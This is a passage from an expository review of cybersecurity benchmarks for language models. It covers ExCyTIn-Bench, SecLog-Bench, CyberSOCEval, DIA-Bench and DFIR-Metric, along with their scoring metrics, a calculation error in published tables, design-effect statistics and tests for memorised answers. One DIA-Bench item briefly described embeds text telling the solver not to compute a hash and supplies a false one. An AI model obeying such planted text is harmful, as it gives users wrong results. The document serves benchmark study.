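One of their sample questions matches this path. It begins with a suspicious sign-in from an anonymous network address and asks for the SID (a Windows account identifier) of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. Attackers use such rules to hide or redirect a victim's email.

The question algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove repeated alerts, and if the graph has separate pieces, keep the largest.
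2. Pick a start alert and an end alert.
3. Among the entities attached to the start alert, find those farthest from the end alert and choose two as background for the question.
4. Among the entities attached to the end alert, find those farthest from the start alert and choose one as the answer.
5. Give a language model the two alerts, the background entities and the answer. It writes a short context and a question, with instructions not to reveal the answer.
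6. Find the shortest path from the start alert to the answer and have the model turn it into a step-by-step solution.

Choosing the farthest entities lengthens the path, so the agent is less likely to find the answer in the first record it opens. The model controls only the wording, but it can still make mistakes. For example, if the end alert mentions two accounts, "the account involved" could mean either, and the algorithm has no step that checks for this. Wu and colleagues filtered the questions afterwards.

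The number of questions grows with the square of the number of alerts. The smallest incident produced 16 questions and the largest 4,624, which are the squares of 4 and 68. The largest incident therefore supplied 61% of the 7,542 questions, and many of those share alerts and paths, so they are far from independent. For the test set, Wu and colleagues took about 70% of the questions from small incidents and no more than 100 from any large one, which left 589 test questions. They tried many random splits into training and test sets and kept the one with the least overlap between paths, because a model could otherwise reuse a path from a training question on a test question.

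### Credit for getting part of the way

The path also allows partial credit. A correct answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the scorer checks whether it contains anything from the earlier steps of the solution. The step just before the answer earns 0.4, and each earlier step earns 0.4 times as much as the step after it, so the next one back earns 0.16. An answer that contains several steps earns the sum of their scores.

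For the inbox question, an agent that submits the right user ID but no SID earns 0.4. If a longer solution goes from a network address to an account and then to a file, an agent that names the wrong file scores 0.4 for giving only the account, 0.16 for only the address and 0.56 for both.

Microsoft (2025), whose researchers led the project, describes this as a reward for each investigative action, but the published algorithm checks only the submitted answer. An agent earns nothing if it finds the right user ID but leaves it out of a wrong answer, or if it runs out of turns. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark on reconstructing attacks, notes that tests in this area still mostly score final outputs such as answers and reports.

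The scoring also favours long answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it marks an answer correct if the agent names two candidates and one of them is right. They argue that security experts would find a shortlist of two helpful. They checked 163 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no mistakes. This is good evidence that the judge follows the rule, but a stricter rule would give lower scores.

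The best result in the paper is an average reward of 0.606, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o scored 0.293, and Microsoft had reported 0.562 for GPT-5 in October 2025. Because the reward includes partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers could be anywhere from 28% to 61%, though it is probably near the top of that range. In the smallest incident, for example, it averaged 0.764 over 11 questions, which under the partial credit available there must come from eight correct answers and one score of 0.4.

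Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so 0.606 is a poor guide to the best models a year later. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security-focused model, reports newer runs on 84 of the questions, but its scores aren't comparable because it allows only six queries per question and accepts only exact answers. It also checks whether each correct answer appeared in the results of the agent's queries, which helps rule out lucky guesses but doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

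### How much investigation do the questions need?

If path length measures difficulty, rewards should fall as paths get longer. Wu and colleagues averaged the rewards of the models they tested:

| Path length (lines in the graph) | Average reward | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 413 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 98 |
| 7 | 0.328 | 31 |

One more item has a path of length 9. The reward falls with the first increase in path length, barely changes with the second, and is nearly as high for the longest paths in the table as for the shortest. Wu and colleagues suggest that some long paths have an easier alternative that the graph doesn't show, and they note that 31 items are too few to be sure. Of the test items, 78% have a path of length 1 or 3, so they need at most one intermediate entity.

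The wording of the questions may explain part of this. The inbox question mentions the suspicious inbox rule, so if the database holds only one alert of that type, an agent could search for it directly and ignore the sign-in. The agent then wouldn't need to follow the path the algorithm used to find the answer.

Another experiment fits this explanation. GPT-4o averaged 0.260 with the full database for each incident, 0.459 with only the alert tables, and 0.213 with everything except the alert tables. Wu and colleagues had expected the higher score with only the alert tables because the questions come from those tables, and they also cite the noise in the other logs. ExCyTIn-Bench therefore largely tests how well an agent uses alerts that detection software has already raised. An undetected attack would leave no such alerts. The version without alert tables is closer to that situation, but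 the algorithm does not guarantee that the remaining logs contain every answer.

### Attacks that can run again

New questions about an old incident still use the same logs, whereas SecLog-Bench makes the attacks themselves repeatable. Wang and colleagues set up 29 attack scenarios in isolated virtual networks. In 25 of them, the attacker exploits a known vulnerability. In the most elaborate scenario, the attacker moves through a cluster of 26 machines in ten hops. Each run takes at most 70 minutes, including 20 minutes of recording. Adding a scenario takes less work if the platform already supports the type of software it uses.

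During each run, the platform records system activity, application logs and network traffic. These records are hard to combine because they describe the same event in different ways. One web request may cause dozens of system operations, and the address in the network record may differ from the one on the machine. The platform therefore records extra markers, such as the start and end of each request, so that a program can match a request to its effects. Rules then remove repetitive events and arrange the rest into an *evidence window*, an extract that covers one part of the attack.

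The model has to identify how far the attack has progressed, using only the evidence in the window. "Preparation" means that a malicious request has arrived or the attacker is probing, but the server hasn't visibly acted on the attack. "Execution" means that the server has processed the malicious input and carried out a related operation. "Result" requires a visible consequence, such as stolen data leaving the server. If a window contains evidence for several stages, the correct answer is the most advanced one.

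An application log might show a request containing a command to print the server's list of user accounts, followed by a success code. The code shows only that the server answered the request. If the system log also shows the command running and the network record shows account entries being sent to the attacker, the right label is "result".

### A label for insufficient evidence

Wang and colleagues' fourth label, "stage unclosed", is for windows that show part of an attack but not enough evidence to establish any of the three stages. It doesn't mean the activity is harmless. In one such window, a server repeatedly accepts SSH connections and starts new processes, but no command, file change or other effect is visible. Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, called this "execution", although a server starts processes in the same way for ordinary logins.

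Templates such as the failed-login question always have a definite answer, as does every question in ExCyTIn-Bench, so a model loses no points on them for never expressing uncertainty. In SecLog-Bench, such a model gets a quarter of the items wrong, because 54 of the 216 windows in the final set have the label for uncertainty. The other three labels also have 54 windows each. This even split makes the labels easy to compare but doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs in real investigations.

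The rules generate a proposed label for each window, but two reviewers make the final decision. They checked all 216 windows, agreed on 92% and settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues can produce new logs automatically, but adding test items of the same quality requires more human review.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, labelled 96 of the 216 windows correctly (44.44%). Random guessing would get about 25%. Every model assigned a definite stage to at least half of the "unclosed" windows, where the evidence was insufficient, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 93%. Qwen3-8B also made the opposite error, labelling 42% of the other windows "unclosed".

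The labels are balanced across the whole set but unbalanced within each group of scenarios. Of the 58 windows from scenarios with PHP or C software, 27 are "result" and only two are "execution". Of the 92 from Java scenarios, 36 are "execution" and 12 are "result". Someone who knew each group's totals and always gave its most common label would get 89 windows (41%) right. The tested models hadn't seen the totals, so this doesn't explain their scores. But a model trained on the benchmark could learn the pattern if it can tell from the windows what type of software is running.

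Scores also depend on how the rules present the evidence. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 96 windows in several formats. It labelled 27% correctly from the original records, 29% from a shortened list and 50% when the shortened evidence was arranged to show which records belonged together. In the arranged format, it scored only 33% on the full set of 216 windows. Unless its answers changed between runs, it got 20% of the other 120 right, so the 96 must have been easier than the rest. The comparison between formats is still fair because all used the same windows.

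Each model had to give a label and explain its reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored the explanations against reference versions that GPT-5.5 had drafted, Claude Opus 4.7 had reviewed and people had confirmed. By this measure, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct labels came with reliable reasoning, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have scored higher partly because its maker, OpenAI, also makes GPT-5.5 and one of the two models that helped to grade the explanations. Any such bias wouldn't affect the accuracy of the labels. In a separate check of 352 explanations, people who couldn't see the grading models' verdicts agreed with the final decisions 89% of the time, which limits how large the bias could be.

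Every window in SecLog-Bench comes from an attack, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would raise false alarms. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) include false alarms in *SIR-Bench*, which also uses a repeatable simulation. They replay 129 patterns from real, anonymised incidents in a cloud environment, which gives 794 test cases. Their own agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but dismissed only 73.4% of the false alarms.

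### Letting a model write the questions

CyberSOCEval, from researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, relies much less on rules. For its malware questions, Deason and colleagues ran malicious programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated system that records what a program does. They gave the reports to Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and told it to act as an expert from a security operations centre and write interview questions. For each of eight topics, it wrote a question with possible answers. A language model then checked the result in a second pass. If there was a fault, the first model tried again until it produced a valid question or reached a limit on attempts. Security experts then checked every question and edited those that needed it. The process produced 609 questions.

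Another 588 questions cover 45 threat intelligence reports, which describe the methods of particular attackers. For some of these, a model first extracted relationships from the text, such as which group uses which malware, and then wrote questions that connect several of them. This resembles the graph method in ExCyTIn-Bench, but the graph is less reliable because its connections come from a model's reading of prose rather than from fields in alert records. If the model misreads a sentence, both the question and its answer can be wrong. Expert review is essential for catching these errors because the second pass may miss them: CyberSOCEval used only Llama models to generate and filter the questions, and related models can share a misreading.

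Deason and colleagues acknowledge that Llama models may do better on questions that other Llama models wrote. They tried to reduce this bias by having experts edit the questions, but don't rule it out.

The tested models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of those about threat reports. The malware scores are corrected figures, published after Microsoft researchers found a bug in the benchmark's code. Both ranges look low partly because a question can have several correct options, and a model must choose all of them and no others. Random guessing would succeed on 0.63% of the malware questions and 1.7% of the threat report questions.

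Microsoft criticises CyberSOCEval for giving models fixed evidence, whereas an agent in ExCyTIn-Bench has to search for it. Microsoft is promoting its own benchmark, but the difference is real and affects what a correct answer demonstrates. Deason and colleagues found that shortening the sandbox reports had very little effect on scores. The cuts may have removed only irrelevant material, or models may be able to answer some questions from general knowledge, which was one of Wu and colleagues' reasons for rejecting freely written questions. An illustrative question in the CyberSOCEval paper, about which Windows function best indicates a certain attack technique, can be answered this way. Running the test without the reports would show how many of the real questions can be too.

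## What do many versions of one question measure?

A model that answers four of five instances of the failed-login template correctly has solved the template at least once, but not every time. Benchmarks can report either result, and the two can look very different. Suppose the model has the same probability *p* of answering any instance correctly, and each result is independent of the others. It then solves at least one of *k* instances with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For five instances:

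| Chance of answering one instance correctly | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 77% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Researchers usually call the rate of succeeding in at least one of *k* attempts *pass@k*, and some call the rate of succeeding in all *k* attempts *pass^k*. More attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so neither figure means much without the value of *k*.

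Pass@k suits a CTF puzzle because a player can submit several flags and the server accepts only the right one. An analyst who asks a model which address attacked web-03 can't check the answer this way. If the model is right about one log in five, the analyst can't tell which of its five answers to trust, so a measure of how often the model solves every instance is closer to what the analyst needs.

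### The four metrics of DIA-Bench

DIA-Bench was an early attempt to measure this consistency with security templates. Tihanyi and colleagues gave its 750 questions, five from each of 150 templates, to 25 models. The prompt told the model that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I do not know" scored zero. They defined four metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task Success Rate | The number of correct answers to the *k* instances of one template |
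| Confidence Index | The percentage of templates with all *k* instances correct |
| Near Miss Score | The number of templates with at least 80% of instances correct, but not all |
| Reliability Score | The points for all items added together and divided by *k* |

The Confidence Index is pass^k under another name and doesn't measure how confident a model is. The Reliability Score is (*C* − 2*W*)/*k*, where *C* is the number of correct answers and *W* is the number of wrong ones. For 150 templates, it ranges from −300 to 150.

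Tihanyi and colleagues published results for each instance of three of the security templates, enough for a small example. ChatGPT-4o, the chat product, could run code and use the web, while o1-mini had no tools.

| Template | o1-mini | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key hidden in an image | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 5 skipped |
| Recover a key from a compiled program | 5 skipped | 5 skipped |
| Compute the hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a text that tells the solver not to bother and supplies a hash of its own | 4 wrong, 1 skipped | 3 correct, 2 wrong |

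The Task Success Rates for o1-mini are 4, 0 and 0. Its Confidence Index is 0% because it didn't solve any template five times, and its Near Miss Score is 1 because of the image template. It gave four correct and five wrong answers, so its Reliability Score is (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. ChatGPT-4o has Task Success Rates of 0, 0 and 3, a Confidence Index of 0%, a Near Miss Score of 0 and a Reliability Score of (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2. It gave fewer correct answers than o1-mini but has a higher Reliability Score because it gave fewer wrong ones.

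If o1-mini had also found the key in the fifth image, its Confidence Index would have risen from 0% to 33%, its Near Miss Score would have fallen to zero, and its Reliability Score would have risen to −0.6. The Confidence Index would change this much only because the example has three templates. In the full benchmark, one template changes it by two-thirds of a percentage point.

The point system also makes skipping the better choice when a model's probability *p* of being right is below two-thirds, because the expected score from answering, *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, is then negative.

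### Results, and a mistake in the table

ChatGPT-4o answered 418 of the 750 questions correctly (55.7%), skipped 91 and got 241 wrong. It solved all five instances of 58 templates (38.67%), some but not all instances of 52, and no instances of 40. It therefore solved at least one instance of 73.3% of the templates.

Asking a question more than once matters because a benchmark with one instance per template would have counted each of those 52 templates as solved or unsolved largely by luck. Still, the results are far from random. If ChatGPT-4o had the same 55.7% chance of solving each instance, whatever the template, it would have solved at least one of five instances in 98% of templates and all five in only 5%. The real figures are much closer together because it could reliably do some kinds of task and not others.

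| Model | Correct answers | At least one of five | All five | Reliability Score in the paper | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 55.7% | 73.3% | 38.67% | −64 | −12.8 |
| o1-mini | 35.9% | 48.0% | 21.34% | −26.6 | −26.6 |
| GPT-4o, without tools | 24.3% | 34.0% | 17.33% | −162.8 | −162.8 |

ChatGPT-4o's reported Reliability Score of −64 is a mistake. Tihanyi and colleagues added up the model's points, 418 − 2 × 241 = −64, but didn't divide by five as their formula requires. The correct score is −12.8, which is better than o1-mini's −26.6. This contradicts their statement that o1-mini beat ChatGPT-4o and had the best score of all the models.

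Tihanyi and colleagues' October 2024 version already included the −64 but not o1-mini. In the November version, they added o1-mini and made the wrong comparison. The abstract in the conference proceedings still says o1-mini has the best judgement about which tasks to attempt.

That last claim could still be true, because the Reliability Score mixes judgement with ability. o1-mini skipped 58% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 27% for ChatGPT-4o. If o1-mini's 52 misformatted attempts to skip counted as skips instead of wrong answers, its Reliability Score would rise to (269 − 2 × 149)/5 = −5.8, again ahead of ChatGPT-4o's. But ChatGPT-4o was right more often when it answered (63% of the time, against 57% for o1-mini). The ranking therefore depends on how misformatted skips are counted and on what "judgement" means.

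All 25 models had a Reliability Score below zero, so a program that answered "I do not know" to every question would have ranked first with a score of 0. That ranking is defensible if a wrong answer really does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, but it means readers also need the number of correct answers to interpret the score.

Two of the Near Miss Scores are impossible. GPT-4o has the highest score in the table, 29, which Tihanyi and colleagues use to illustrate the risks of pass@k. That score requires 29 templates with four correct answers each, or 116 correct answers. The 26 templates that GPT-4o solved every time add another 130, which brings the total to 246, but GPT-4o gave only 182 correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's score of 20 is impossible for the same reason.

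The skips were inconsistent too. ChatGPT-4o skipped all five instances of nine templates but only some instances of another 32. GPT-4o skipped 67 of the 500 questions in security and computer science. It skipped only three of the 250 in mathematics, although it couldn't run code and got most of them wrong. A model that skips one instance of a template and attempts the next probably isn't estimating its own ability well.

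### Are newer models more consistent?

The models tested in DIA-Bench are now two years old, so their scores are of historical interest. The best recent evidence on consistency comes from outside security, in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It covers 15 agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and repeats identical tasks instead of drawing new instances from templates. The tasks come from GAIA, which has general questions that often require web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

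The newest models in the tracker are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability has risen much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is still large for every model, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers measure the consistency of outcomes with the formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so a high score does not mean that an agent solves many tasks. The lowest-ranked agent in the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency of 0.80, nearly the same as the 0.83 of the top-ranked agent, which solves 74.6%.

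As in DIA-Bench, the formula was wrong at first. It overestimated the variation between runs, so any task without a unanimous result scored zero. Four people outside the team spotted the error. Such metrics are easy to get wrong, and checking them against a handful of made-up results takes a few minutes.

Models are also still poor at skipping questions they can't answer. *TrustDABench* (2026) tests them on data-analysis questions, some of which can't be answered from the data. GPT-5.5 was the best at refusing these, but every model still answered most of them. Qwen3.7-Max did not even partly refuse 80% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 83% in the other. In DIA-Bench, the usual reason to skip a question was that it was too hard rather than unanswerable, but an analyst needs a model that can recognise both kinds.

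### Forensic questions, three times each

DFIR-Metric, a 2025 benchmark, uses the same metrics on tasks closer to defensive work. DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response, the job of collecting evidence after a break-in and dealing with the damage. The benchmark has three modules, and only the second uses templates. The first has 700 fixed multiple-choice questions, each asked three times with the correct option in a random position. The third has about 500 fixed tasks in which the model writes a program to search a disk image.

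In the second module, a generator fills hand-written templates with new log lines, keys, files and attacker actions. One template hides a flag in a block of encoded data and gives the model the key to decode it. Some templates are modified from DIA-Bench, so the two benchmarks partly overlap. The models could not run code, though many of the tasks, such as reverse engineering and sorting through large logs, normally require it.

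The module has 50 templates with three instances each, although its description leaves unclear whether 150 is the number of templates or instances. The results show that each model gave 150 answers in total. GPT-4.1 got 47 of them right and has a Confidence Index of 28%. If there were 150 templates, 28% would be 42 templates, and solving each of them three times would take 126 correct answers. With 50 templates, 28% is 14 templates, which takes 42 correct answers and is consistent with the 47 reported. The Reliability Score therefore runs from −100 to 50, not from −300 to 150 as the paper states.

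| Model | Correct | Skipped | Wrong | Reliability Score | Confidence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 0 | 103 | −53.0 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 18 | 86 | −42.0 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43 | 18 | 89 | −45.0 | 22% |
| Grok 3 | 40 | 5 | 105 | −56.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 1 | 111 | −61.3 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 0 | 132 | −82.0 | 12% |

GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4o in the Confidence Index by one template, 14 to 13. GPT-4o has the better Reliability Score because it skipped 18 questions, while GPT-4.1 attempted them all. The results table contains another impossible figure. It lists a Confidence Index of 20% for GPT-4o-mini, which requires at least 30 correct answers, but only 27 correct answers. None of the models are current, and the developers left out reasoning models, which they expected to do somewhat better.

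The Near Miss Score is uninformative with three instances because it is always zero. A model that misses one instance gets 67% correct, which is below the 80% threshold. A near miss is possible only with at least five instances.

DFIR-Metric also introduced the *Task Understanding Score*, which gives partial credit. It is the share of criteria that each response meets, averaged over all responses. If one response meets three of four criteria and another meets one, the score is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 50%. The developers used it only for the third module's disk searches, which are not templated. The four criteria for those searches are finding the right file system in the disk image, using the right path to the image, searching for the right text in the right way, and choosing the right type of file.

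On these tasks GPT-4.1 had the highest Task Understanding Score, 38.5%, but only one of its programs found the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five tasks and scored 24.8%. Partial credit can separate models that would otherwise all score near zero, but here it didn't rank them by the number of tasks they solved. An investigator can't use a program that has the right path and search text but crashes.

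### Why 750 items are not 750 pieces of evidence

All 18 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers in the template module came from six templates, and it solved all three instances of each. It failed every instance of the other 44 templates. A single instance of each template would have given the same 12%, so the extra 100 questions added nothing to the estimate.

A model that can count failed logins in one log can probably count them in the next, so a second instance of the same template adds less information than a question from a new template. Statisticians measure how similar results are within a template with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho). It is 0 if results on instances of the same template are no more alike than results on unrelated questions, and 1 if all instances of a template always share the same result.

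ChatGPT-4o's results in DIA-Bench give an idea of how large ρ can be. It answered two randomly chosen instances of the same template both correctly about 47% of the time. For two unrelated questions, the figure would be 0.557², or 31%. Dividing the difference by 0.557 × 0.443, the variance of a single answer, gives a ρ between 0.63 and 0.67, a range because the published totals don't determine it exactly. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 in DFIR-Metric gives roughly 0.85 to 0.9.

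Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*. With *k* instances per template it is:

> design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

The *effective number* is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score. It equals the number of items divided by the design effect. For 750 items from 150 templates and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the effective number is 750/3.4, or about 221. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.6 to 6.6 percentage points.

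More instances hardly help. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, here 150/0.6 = 250, and can never exceed it. DIA-Bench offers files with 1, 5, 10 and 100 instances per template, which would compare as follows if ρ were 0.6:

| Instances per template | Items | Effective number | Margin if items were independent | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
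| 1 | 150 | 150 | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 750 | 221 | 3.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 1,500 | 234 | 2.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 15,000 | 248 | 0.8 points | 6.2 points |

Treating the 15,000 items as independent would give a margin of error nearly eight times too small. Adding templates reduces the true margin much more than adding instances does. A set of 750 items, made from 375 templates with two instances each, would have an effective number of 469 and a margin of 4.5 points. But new instances take far less work to produce, so benchmarks tend to grow by adding instances rather than templates.

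These margins apply if the templates are a sample of a wider range of security tasks, which is nearly always how people read a benchmark score. If someone cares only about these 150 templates, the only uncertainty is how the model would do on other instances of them. The margin for 750 items is then about 2.3 points, and it shrinks towards zero as instances are added. A company that wants to automate only one task, such as the failed-login question, is in this position and should generate as many instances as is practical.

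The same correction applies to any benchmark with grouped questions. ExCyTIn-Bench's 589 test questions come from eight incidents, so a ρ of 0.1 within an incident would cut their effective number to about 71.

Comparisons between models are less affected because the models usually answer questions from the same templates. The simplest sound method is to compute each model's score on every template, subtract one model's score from the other's, and base the margin of error on how much the 150 differences vary. Without those differences, a small gap is weak evidence that one model is better. If points cluster within templates as strongly as correct answers do, the margin on ChatGPT-4o's Reliability Score of −12.8 is about 27 points either way. Its lead over o1-mini is 13.8 points, so even the corrected ranking could easily change with another set of templates.

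### Why a model solves one instance and misses another

A model that solves three of five failed-login instances may have missed the other two because they are harder, with longer logs or a smaller gap between the busiest addresses. Or the instances may be equally hard and the model inconsistent. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Tihanyi and colleagues saw something like this when they asked ChatGPT-4o to add two numbers. Sometimes it wrote a short program, and sometimes it answered directly, as if the sum were trivial, and gave a number that was close but wrong.

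Trying each of the five instances five times can separate these explanations, but trying each one once can't. If the model solves three instances on every run and the other two on none, the instances differ and the designer should look for the cause. If it solves each instance three times out of five, the instances are equally hard and the model is erratic. The overall score is 15 out of 25 in both cases, but taking a majority vote over several runs would help only the erratic model.

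Educational testers have studied differences between instances for decades, since two students who get different versions of a question should have the same chance of passing. They call the instances of one template an *item family*. The usual starting point is a model in which a student's chance of success depends on the gap between the student's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*:

> chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

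When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. An item-family model adds a second level, in which each family has an average difficulty and the difficulties of its instances vary around that average with standard deviation σ. Setting σ to zero treats all instances in a family as interchangeable. Estimating each instance's difficulty separately ignores the fact that the instances share a template. The item-family model lies between these two approaches and estimates σ from the data.

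For instance, suppose a student's ability is one unit above the family's average difficulty. If σ is 1, the student has a 73% chance of answering an average instance correctly, an 88% chance on one that is a standard deviation easier, and a 50% chance on one that is a standard deviation harder. If σ were 0.1, the last two chances would be 75% and 71%, so it would matter little which version the student got.

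This partly addresses Gierl and Lai's worry that nobody can try out thousands of generated questions on real candidates. Testers still have to try out a sample of instances to estimate the family's average difficulty and its spread, but they can then use a new instance without a trial if they allow for the extra uncertainty. The method also assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, and a rare outlier such as the picoCTF instance with a key of zero would break that assumption.

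These statistical models work well in education partly because tests there have thousands of test-takers, which AI benchmarks lack. A benchmark might cover 25 AI models, many of them closely related. But an AI model can attempt the same instance a hundred times without getting tired or remembering it, which no student can do, so repeated runs can replace some of the missing test-takers. DIA-Bench and the template module of DFIR-Metric ran each model only once on each instance, so their results can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the instances and how much from the models.

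### Finding the templates a model reliably fails

Average scores also hide which tasks a model can't do, and a few instances per template aren't enough to identify them reliably. A model with a 50% success rate on a template will fail five instances in a row about 3% of the time. In a benchmark with 150 such templates, four or five would look impossible for the model just by chance. To be 95% sure that a model fails a given template at least 90% of the time, a tester would need to see 29 failures in a row. Running that many instances of every template would take a lot of testing, most of it on templates that are obviously not that hard.

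QuickScope, the search tool by Lundy and colleagues, spends its budget more selectively. It starts with a few templates and keeps a range of plausible error rates for each. It then repeats these steps:

1. Test the template with the highest error rate so far, and the other template whose error rate could plausibly be the highest.
2. Add new templates from time to time. The tool picks about half of them at random and can pick the rest by predicting which ones will be hard from the results so far.
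3. When the bottom of a template's range passes a set threshold, such as 90%, certify the template as hard and stop testing it.

Lundy and colleagues ran QuickScope on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, with 20,000 questions per search. They used three benchmarks that generate questions, one about arithmetic and logic, one about grids and one about economics. To check the results, they tested the model on more questions from the highest-ranked templates in each search, until each of those templates had at least 200. On the first two benchmarks, the ten hardest templates that QuickScope found had an average error rate above 99%. A search that spread the same number of questions evenly over all templates found ones with an average error rate below 98%.

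The gap is small because both benchmarks contain many nearly impossible templates. More usefully, QuickScope largely avoided false alarms, which are templates that look hard at first but turn out to be moderately difficult. Nobody appears to have applied it to a security benchmark yet. Hard templates might be rarer there, and the advantage might be larger.

The search also depends on what counts as hard. When Lundy and colleagues looked for the highest error rates in the arithmetic and logic benchmark, most of the top 100 templates were chains of seven to ten steps. When they gave more weight to errors on simple-looking problems, 89% of the top 100 had only two or three steps. The two lists shared just six templates. The second kind of list would probably be more valuable for a log benchmark, because an analyst would want to know if a model miscounts in a log with 50 lines, while errors in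 a log with a million lines are unsurprising.

Hard templates also tend to resemble one another. On the same benchmark, a search with an 80% threshold certified 81 templates, all of them arithmetic tasks. After Lundy and colleagues added a penalty for similarity to templates already certified, the search found only 46, but six of them were linear equations, a weakness the first search had missed.

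QuickScope can find a weakness only if the designer's templates isolate it. Suppose a model answers the failed-login question correctly except when the hour ends at midnight, because it mishandles the change of date. It will fail about one instance in 24, and the template will look easy. Lundy and colleagues let the designer choose which parameters define a template and which vary at random within it. If each starting hour is a separate template, the 23:00 template will stand out because the model always fails it.

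## Do newly generated questions protect against memorised answers?

A memorised answer is useless if the new instance has a different answer. For example, the generator might write a new log in which a different address made the most failed logins. The protection fails when the generator produces an instance that has already leaked. If a template has *d(t)* equally likely instances and *m* of them have leaked, this happens with probability *m*/*d(t)*.

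The failed-login template has 88,270,080 instances, so after a million of them leak, a new question from it has only about a 1.1% chance of being a leaked one. The catalogue template that asks which type of weakness is behind a vulnerability has just 700 instances if the designer fills its slot from a list of 700 vulnerabilities. After 500 of those leak, the chance is 71%.

The effect on scores can be large. Suppose a model remembers every leaked answer and would solve half of all instances without any help from memory. Its expected score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × *m*/*d(t)*:

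| Template | Leaked instances | Chance that a new instance has leaked | Expected score | Chance of solving five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no leaks | 0 | 0% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Failed logins | 1,000,000 of 88,270,080 | 1.1% | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| Public vulnerabilities | 500 of 700 | 71% | 86% | 46% |

For the failed-login template, even 1.1% is probably too high. The question mentions only a host and an hour, so it has 960 possible wordings, and each wording belongs to 91,948 instances with different answers or failure counts. To recall the right answer, the model would have to recognise the log, but the generator writes new surrounding lines each time.

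The 71% figure for the vulnerabilities could be too low, because the formula assumes that all instances are equally likely. If the designer preferred well-known vulnerabilities and those had leaked first, a new draw would more often be one that had already leaked.

A memorised answer is also more likely to be right by chance when a template has few possible answers. The shark problem has five, so an answer memorised from one instance will be right for about one new instance in five. The failed-login template has 508 (254 addresses, each with "yes" or "no").

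### New wording, same answer

Rewording a question protects much less than changing its answer. A designer could replace "Which type of weakness is behind CVE-2023-34362?" with "Which CWE entry describes the flaw in CVE-2023-34362?", but the answer would still be CWE-89. The new wording might keep a model that had memorised the exact sentence from recalling the answer, but it wouldn't affect one that had learned to connect the CVE number with the answer. Language models are also good at recognising paraphrases.

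The designer can't fix this by changing the answer, because the answer is a fact about the world. The designer can only ask about other vulnerabilities, which eventually run out, or invent some, which turns the question into a test of reading the supplied documents. Questions about logs don't have this limitation because the generator invents the events.

### Have models memorised existing security tests?

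Lee and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing old hacking challenges with new ones. The old set was 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The new set came from the five live competitions, held in July and August 2025. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges.

The researchers ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in each of two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, for six combinations in total. Each combination had up to three attempts at a challenge, at about $3 per attempt, and one correct flag counted as success. On average, the combinations solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six did better on the old set. The best combination, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 19.4% of the old challenges and 9.7% of the live ones.

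This comparison doesn't show that any particular answer was memorised. Lee and colleagues inferred contamination partly from dates, since players had published solutions to many of the old challenges before the models' training data ended. They also reran D-CIPHER on the old challenges with an extra instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35.

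The paper attributes much of this drop to contamination, but the evidence is weak. An agent that followed the instruction literally would also have to ignore everything it knew about security. The drop is 3.9 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 4.7 points that two independent sets of 360 results would have. The true margin may be smaller because both versions were tested on the same challenges.

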